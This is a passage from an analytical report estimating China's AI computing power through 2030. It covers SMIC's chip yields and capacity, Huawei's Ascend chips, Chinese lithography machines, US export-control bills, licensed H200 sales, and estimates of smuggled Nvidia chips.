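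This method, called multipatterning, is slow and expensive. A layer that takes four exposures occupies the machine four times as long, and the wafer needs extra etching and coating between exposures. Each pattern must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so every added step makes a defect more likely. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-equivalent process before the end of the decade.

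SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million, but TSMC plans to introduce denser processes in 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI therefore expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage in transistor density.

SMIC has expanded quickly despite these difficulties. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could start about 45,000 wafers a month on processes of 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, 60,000 at the end of 2026 and 80,000 at the end of 2027. They called these figures conservative and left out Huawei's factories, which according to some reports could together produce more than SMIC.

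China probably has enough immersion machines to go well beyond 80,000 wafers a month. It has more than 300 DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). For a rough estimate, suppose that an ASML machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 80% of the time, and that an advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. One machine could then handle about 2,900 wafers a month, so 80,000 wafers would take about 27 machines. Real factories probably need more, and many of the 300 machines make memory and older chips. But Patel and colleagues note that even ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which it may still sell to China, can print 7-nanometre chips. Keeping its existing machines running may therefore matter more to China than buying new ones.

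### Yields and the number of wafers

Published estimates of SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, range from about 35% to 65%. Yield depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area.

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, D is 0.26, and the same factory would get a yield of only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. The formula also gives yields for Huawei's AI chips:

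| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | 400 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | 665 | 18% | 14 |
| Largest practical size | 800 | 12% | 8 |

This probably explains why Huawei used much smaller dies in the 950 than in the 910C. The 70% figure is only an assumption, but it puts the 950's yield at the bottom of the published range. A 65% yield on the same die would require fewer than half as many defects.

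An Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. With a 35% yield and 80% of chips surviving packaging, one wafer provides about 20 chips, or 10 H100e. With a 65% yield, it provides 19 H100e. The N+4 process would raise these figures to about 12 and 23 H100e if speed increases in proportion to transistor count, which seems a fair assumption because the 910C and the 950 have almost the same speed per square millimetre.

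These figures give the number of wafers SMIC would have to start each month to match the memory forecasts, using N+3 for 2028 and N+4 afterwards:

| Huawei's output, if memory is the limit | Wafers a month at 65% yield | Wafers a month at 35% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e in 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 million H100e in 2029 | 15,000 | 28,000 |
| 12 million H100e in 2030 | 44,000 | 83,000 |
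| 18 million H100e in 2030 | 67,000 | 124,000 |

In 2028 Huawei would need at most a tenth of SMIC's planned capacity. By 2030 Huawei could need all of it, while phone makers and rival AI chip designers such as Cambricon would also want wafers. Logic dies are therefore not likely to become the limit until around 2030, and then only if Chinese memory production grows about as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

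### Slower chips and LogicFolding

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In 4-bit arithmetic, which favors Nvidia, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, close to McGuire's forecast. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend chip expected to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

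Huawei wants the 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but N+4 adds only 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Unless Huawei also improves the design, each 970 will need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950, either in larger dies or in more dies per package. Faster chips will make large clusters easier to build but won't do much to increase the total computing power that China gets from each wafer.

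The same is true of LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to build logic dies in two or more layers. It would join the layers by hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads on one piece of silicon directly against pads on another. The connections are dense enough to split a single circuit between layers, so signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei reports that its first phone processor built this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors in the same area, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. It plans to use the technique in AI chips from 2030, starting with the Ascend 990, and to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

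A two-layer chip still uses two layers' worth of silicon, so LogicFolding does little to relieve a shortage of wafers. If Ascend chips gained the same 13% in clock speed, computing power per wafer would rise by at most 13%, and chips lost in bonding would reduce that gain.

Those losses could be large, because if a factory bonds untested dies, the stack works only if both dies do. Epoch AI calculates that about half of the stacks made from Kirin-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could avoid most of these losses by testing dies before bonding them, and American export controls don't cover the machines for placing tested dies. But an AI chip produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, which makes a stack much harder to cool. Nvidia is also expected to ship stacked logic in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class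 process.

### Chinese lithography machines

A state-backed company in Shanghai has started to manufacture immersion DUV machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) gives targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

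If 25 machines each worked half as fast as the ASML machine in the earlier illustration, they could expose about 36,000 advanced wafers a month, nearly half of SMIC's planned capacity at the end of 2027. But they would have to print 7-nanometre patterns reliably, and nobody has shown that they can. All About Industries compares them with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008, several chip generations before 7 nanometres. SMIC could more plausibly use them for older chips and move some of its ASML machines to making advanced chips.

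Other evidence suggests that the machines will take years to mature. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese companies have gained market share in etching and deposition tools, but that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long the country's leading lithography company, has only 4% of the market for one older type of machine. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts commercial 7-nanometre production on Chinese immersion machines no earlier than 2032. It applies the 30-year interval between the world's first DUV research tool in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2018 to SMEE's history. This method is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese engineers can study finished machines and hire people who built them.

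According to Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025), former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the official target is to make working chips on it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. James found that the prototype had made no chips by August 2026. China has had particular trouble replicating the precision mirrors that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

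The light source is another obstacle. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed one with an output of more than 15 watts and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to measure power where the light is produced, whereas ASML measures what is left after mirrors have collected it. Early versions of a later ASML machine produced 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production. The experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said he had yet to hear of mass production on a DUV machine that China announced several years ago.

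ASML's history supports doubts that China will mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines by 2030. ASML's demonstration machines had a light source of about 10 watts in 2007, and chipmakers first used EUV for mass production in 2019. At that pace, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to mass production in 2037. China can move faster because it knows which design works, but to reach mass production by 2030 it would need to take five years instead of twelve. Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese lithography machines only after 2030, which looks right for EUV.

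### The MATCH Act

China's existing chipmaking machines come mostly from companies in countries allied with the United States, and American rules only partly cover those companies. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close that gap.

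The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Suppliers would also need licences to sell tools and spare parts to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, or to service their existing machines, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse. Lawmakers have dropped a similar China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, Washington could apply its own rules to foreign machines.

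Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by late November 2026. Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, and that the office of one sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, expects this to happen. The Netherlands is lobbying against it. Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump* reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, and that he thinks the Nvidia controversy has made Congress more favourable to strict controls. Because the act is not yet law, it belongs to the tightened case and not the unchanged one. If it became law at the end of December, the deadline for allies would fall between about June and September 2027.

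Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein think the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level and make maintenance almost impossible, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Critics cited by IO+ respond that Chinese companies could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors, but ASML has a large financial interest in the matter because it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

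The delay before the rules take effect may be a more immediate weakness. Chinese companies could use those months to stockpile machines and spare parts, as they stockpiled millions of memory stacks in the month before the HBM ban took effect. The act would probably still reduce output over several years, because complex machines need new software and expert repairs as well as parts.

### Three outcomes for 2029 and 2030

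The estimates below show how much computing power the logic dies from Chinese factories could provide if there were enough memory for all of them. They assume that AI chips get half of the advanced wafers and that 80% of chips survive packaging. Because a chip takes about five months to make, each year's output is based on capacity at the start of that year.

| Outcome | Advanced wafers a month, start of 2029 and 2030 | Output in 2029 (H100e) | Output in 2030 (H100e) |
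|---|---|---|---|
| Tools cut off from mid-2027 | 60,000 and 54,000 | 3.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Slow progress | 100,000 and 120,000 | 10 million | 12 million |
| Early success with EUV | 100,000 and 120,000 | 10 million | 13 million |

If the United States and its allies cut off tools and servicing in mid-2027, SMIC would have about 70,000 wafer starts a month. The estimate assumes that capacity then shrinks by 10% a year as machines wear out, and that SMIC stays on N+3 with a 35% yield. Beijing could double AI chip output by taking all the advanced wafers away from phones and other products. Memory output would probably fall short of forecasts too, since the act covers CXMT.

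If the present rules continue, slow progress is the most likely outcome. SMIC would add capacity for 20,000 wafer starts a month each year, as Patel and colleagues expected for 2027, and move to N+4 with a 50% yield. Capacity would double between the end of 2026 and the start of 2030, which TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes as possible. Yields of 35% to 65% would give enough logic for 9 to 16 million H100e in 2030. Memory would still limit production to only about 4 million H100e in 2029. Logic would become the limit in 2030 only if memory production came close to Epoch AI's optimistic case.

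In the early-success case for EUV, the Shenzhen prototype makes working chips in 2028 and factories start using Chinese EUV machines in 2030. The chance of this is probably below 5%, and it would add little output by 2030. Moving a tenth of that year's AI wafers to an EUV process as dense as TSMC's N3P would add about 0.2 million H100e at a 35% yield, which would be respectable for a new process, and only 0.8 million at a 50% yield.

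## Legal chip sales to China from the H20 to the H200

Buying American chips would increase China's computing power much faster than building chip factories. By May 2026 exporters had asked Washington for permission to sell Chinese customers 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, with about four times the total compute of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Six months later, Chinese companies had received at most a few per cent of those chips. American policy accounts for only part of the shortfall.

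### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit American limits, which covered arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the H20 is 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. IFP estimated in spring 2025 that China already had about 1 million H20s, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for over $16 billion. Measured by arithmetic speed, those 1.3 million chips are equivalent to only 195,000 H100s. For inference, they are equivalent to almost 1.6 million H100s if the 20% figure is right.

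IFP wanted the government to stop the order under an existing rule that forbids exports of many otherwise legal chips if the buyer will use them in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP calculated that a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer, so the three buyers would have needed around 500 separate sites to use their order legally. A cluster of 2,700 H20s could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, which is 2% of the central estimate for the largest Chinese training run so far.

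The rules already barred the use of legal H20s in large training runs, but the limit was probably weak in practice. IFP thought Tencent had exceeded it to train a model called Hunyuan-Large, though it inferred this from the model's size because Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took.

Shortly after IFP published its argument in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule, and sales stopped. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). But Beijing discouraged and later barred Chinese companies from buying the chip. ChinaTalk's count of 1.5 million H20s, or 225,000 H100e, ends with the April ban, and there is no sign of large H20 sales since.

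### Trump's approval of the H200

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which makes it a good training chip.

Huawei's progress was one reported reason for the decision. A letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) quotes a report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as Nvidia's NVL72. But Huawei depended on foreign parts to build CloudMatrix, so this was weak evidence that it would be a strong competitor.

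The Commerce Department published its new rule on 15 January 2026. It would now review licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes three of the conditions: exports must not reduce the global production capacity available to American customers, Chinese buyers must have compliance procedures that include screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

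Financial Express (2026) describes two more terms. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity that goes to American customers for domestic use. The chips must also enter the United States before going to China, and they incur a 25% tariff on entering the United States. If the tariff applied to the full $27,000 per chip reportedly quoted to Chinese buyers, 880,000 chips would bring the US government nearly $6 billion.

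The size of the cap depends on which American sales count towards it. If all of Nvidia's AI chips count, the cap would be about 2.5 million H200s, or 2.5 million H100e, a year. This estimate uses the 6.75 million chips that McGuire's assumptions imply Nvidia makes in 2026, and the Institute for Progress's assumption that American customers get three-quarters of the chips that don't go to China. If Chinese orders took production away from other customers, American sales would be lower and the cap would fall to about 1.8 million.

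If instead only American sales of the same model count, the cap would be lower and would shrink over time, because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips. It would be more like a one-time allowance than a yearly one. Even so, the Commerce Department had approved 880,000 chips by May, so if it followed its own rule, the combined caps for Nvidia and AMD chips must have been at least that high.

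### Approvals and deliveries

The approvals became public only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that 150,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that none had shipped by that date. The approved total is equivalent to roughly 880,000 H100e, if AMD's chips are about as fast as the H200. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total production in 2026 is the same.

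In July an American official testified that H200 deliveries had begun, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Almost no chips arrived at first, even though Washington was licensing more buyers (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it began to issue import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

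Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. The chips in Hong Kong would need about 1 gigawatt if they drew as much power per chip as Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 did.

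The consequences for training are easy to work out, because one H200 is one H100e:

| | Chips | One 90-day run at 35% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, in records to 11 May 2026 | 3.44 million | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Yearly cap, if all Nvidia AI chips count | 1.8–2.5 million | 5–7 × 10²⁷ |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 880,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Held in Hong Kong, early November | 600,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
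| Sold in the quarter to 25 October, at most | 90,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Delivered to one large company | 10,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

The 10,000 chips one company received are about enough to repeat Doubao-pro's training run. If one developer had all the chips in Hong Kong, they could support a run three times the size of Grok 4's.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales is an upper limit for the H200, because it covers all licensed products of the Hopper generation, which also includes the H20, and Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would cost about $16 billion at $27,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sold by 25 October, or Reuters' sources gave too high a number.

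On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement came a day after Washington restricted Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and five days after Huang resigned. Nvidia may have been reacting to political pressure at home, but it also had little business to lose. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, said China had largely refused to accept the chips even before the halt, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had told American regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales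 to China will help the US* (2026).

American licensing policy did not change. In mid-November, Nvidia could still apply to sell the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express, while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days after Kress's announcement. The meeting was friendly but did not resolve the chip disputes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes, but the account did not mention chip sales. Trump talked about selling Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). By 2028 or 2029 Blackwell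 will be about as far behind Nvidia's best chips as the H200 is now, so selling it then would continue the present policy with a newer chip.

Both governments treat chips as part of a wider trade bargain, so it is risky to extrapolate from either one's current position. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures over the November rule. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026), doubts that Huang's return will change Beijing's thinking much unless Washington changes the restrictions.

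### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

Congress has been trying to take control of these sales since Trump approved them. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025. It covers any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), and treats chip sales to adversaries much like arms sales, which the administration must report to Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review a licence and could block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill. The House committee still approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, according to Roll Call (2026).

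The bill then stalled for most of the year until the Nvidia scandal revived it. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated a stricter version in November, which would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. How much this would reduce legal imports depends on whether the final text counts the H200 among those chips. If it covers only Blackwell and later generations, it would write the existing ban into law, and the H200 could still be sold under licence. It would, however, stop Trump from allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years.

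Huang met two House committees in a closed session on 1 December and testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Lawmakers focused on smuggling and on his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He still opposes a complete ban on chip sales to China.

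The Overwatch Act has support from both parties (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026), but it was not yet law after the hearing. Its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, favour adding some chip restrictions to that bill. Whether or not this succeeds, Democrats take over both chambers in January, and their Senate leader has promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration. Tighter rules on legal sales therefore look more likely than looser ones over the next year. A complete ban on the H200 is less certain, because Trump would probably resist it.

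### Consent from both governments

The record since early 2025 shows how rarely Washington and Beijing have agreed:

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Legal sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until April 2025 | Allowed the H20 | Allowed it | About 1.5 million H20s (225,000 H100e) |
| April to July 2025 | Blocked the H20 | No ban yet | Almost none |
| July to December 2025 | Allowed the H20 | Discouraged, then barred purchases | Few |
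| January to July 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Withheld approval | Almost none |
| August to mid-November 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Approved small batches | At most 90,000 H100e in the quarter to 25 October |
| Since 17 November 2026 | Licences still possible | Still restricts imports | None, because Nvidia stopped shipping |

In the nearly twenty months after the H20 ban, the two governments hardly ever allowed large sales at the same time. McGuire considered Beijing's refusal a negotiating tactic, and the Institute for Progress expected its bans to be short. Neither view has held up well so far. Beijing kept most of the H200s out for ten months even though its own companies wanted them and Huawei was short of memory. It could still be holding out for Blackwells, but leaving 600,000 good chips in storage shows that it puts a high value on its domestic chip industry.

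A projection for 2030 therefore needs to estimate both how many chips Washington will license for sale to China and how many Beijing will admit, with the smaller number as the limit. Nvidia must also be willing to ship the chips, which was not in doubt until November.

In the unchanged case, legal imports are therefore close to zero a year, and the chips in Hong Kong are the main exception. If Beijing let them in, the one-time gain would be 600,000 H100e, more than the 500,000 H100e of HBM-equipped chips that Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing has become a little more likely to do so, because Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips abroad will press it harder for H200s. But Nvidia's halt may extend to any chips it still owns in Hong Kong.

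The looser case requires both governments to allow the sales for several years. If China received between 880,000 and 2.5 million H200s a year from the start of 2027 to the middle of 2030, it would add 3 to 9 million H100e. At the upper rate, it would import more each year than its factories are likely to make in 2028. Sales of Blackwell chips would raise the total. A B300 is worth 2.5 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2.5 million of them a year would equal about 6 million H100e annually.

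Sales on that scale would also have to continue after Trump leaves office in January 2029, shortly before developers assemble the clusters for the largest runs of 2030. His successor might end them, and so might Beijing once Huawei can supply more of the market. Chinese companies would therefore have reason to buy early and stockpile, as Huawei did with memory before the HBM ban took effect. The chips bought in 2027 and 2028 would then be the most dependable part of the supply, but also the slowest by 2030.

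## Smuggled chips

Smuggling may have given China more computing power than its legal purchases of American chips. ChinaTalk put the legal purchases at 460,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by then, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the computing power in mainland China. Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the flow by looking for chips missing from legitimate supply chains and by studying the market that sells restricted chips in China.

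### Chips that went missing

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025, leaving out smuggling attempts known to have failed. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers (about 141,000 H100e) to a company that was sending them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e.

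These allegations may overstate the flow, because most are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers as arriving there, although prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Counting only the $510 million and none of Megaspeed's missing chips would reduce the total to about 60,000 H100e. But the allegations also leave out any smuggling that investigators or reporters have not found and made public, so they understate the flow in that respect.

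Epoch AI adjusts for both problems, and its assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected affects the estimate most. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints of these ranges give about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate, which lowers the total to about 150,000. Finally, it assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, which raises the total to about 600,000. This is a rough version of the calculation. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

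That range comes almost entirely from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10% to 80%. Dividing 150,000 by these rates gives 1.5 million and about 190,000. Epoch AI based the rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, in which investigators catch a quarter to a third of cases. It argues that investigators should detect smuggling more easily than they can intercept it, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but chip smuggling is only a few years old and nobody has measured its detection rate.

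### The market inside China

Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that a seller normally handles about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers get in other ways.

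The estimate of smuggled chips is very sensitive to sales per seller. If 75 sellers each sold 200 chips a year, the annual total would be 15,000, but at 12,000 each it would be 900,000. Epoch AI's simulation lets sales vary from seller to seller, which makes extreme totals less likely. Its median is 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI ran both simulations many times with random values for uncertain inputs, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the missing-chips estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the market estimate, because both distributions include a few very high values and averaging them pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, but the narrower range is reliable only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods rely partly on the same press reports and probably count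 some of the same chips. The lower limit of 290,000 is therefore a little too high, since each method alone allows for fewer chips.

### Other estimates and trade records

Epoch AI took much of its market method from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In that paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk then projected their figure forward to 2025. The three estimates agree fairly well on the number of chips:

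| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more on computing power than on chip numbers because Epoch AI thinks smugglers handled newer chips. It assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the Financial Times found to be the most popular and widely available restricted chips that summer. The agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work.

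Trade records offer a more independent check. Another Epoch AI study, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. But smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if Chinese customs recorded those higher prices, the difference represents only 90,000 to 140,000 H100e.

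The gap shows that a flow of over 100,000 H100e through one country is plausible, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' records of the same trade can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. It may also include the chips missing from Megaspeed, whose data centres were in Malaysia, so it shouldn't be added to Epoch AI's total. Malaysia's legitimate trade is big enough to hide a flow of that size. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that the country imported $11.3 billion of AI and graphics chips between January 2024 and April 2025.

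Counting individual shipments gives a far lower total. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together these are worth less than 0.5% of the Malaysian trade gap. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records and searched only six months of Chinese government records. A few large deals can also dominate such a count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025.

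In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). That rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is equivalent to about 3,700 such racks, so much of the trade must go undetected if the estimate is right.

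### Prosecutions and prices in 2026

Enforcement became much more active in 2026. Prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case in March, and the US government opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) reports that nine people were charged in Taiwan over smuggled B300s. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June and another 30 in October, but its seizures from the suspected network total only about $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the trade gap.

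Prices suggest that enforcement has had some effect. Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* cites industry sources who put the price of a B300 server in China at nearly 7 million yuan (about $1 million), roughly twice the price in late 2025. The sources say supply shrank after the March prosecution. A standard server has eight chips, or 20 H100e, so buyers pay about $50,000 per H100e, nearly three times the price implied by the Supermicro case.

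Smuggled volumes may have fallen by less than half, even though the price doubled. They would have halved if Chinese buyers had spent the same total amount as before, but demand for computing power in China rose in 2026, and uncertainty over H200 imports probably pushed buyers towards the grey market. High prices also give new smugglers a reason to replace the networks that prosecutors broke up.

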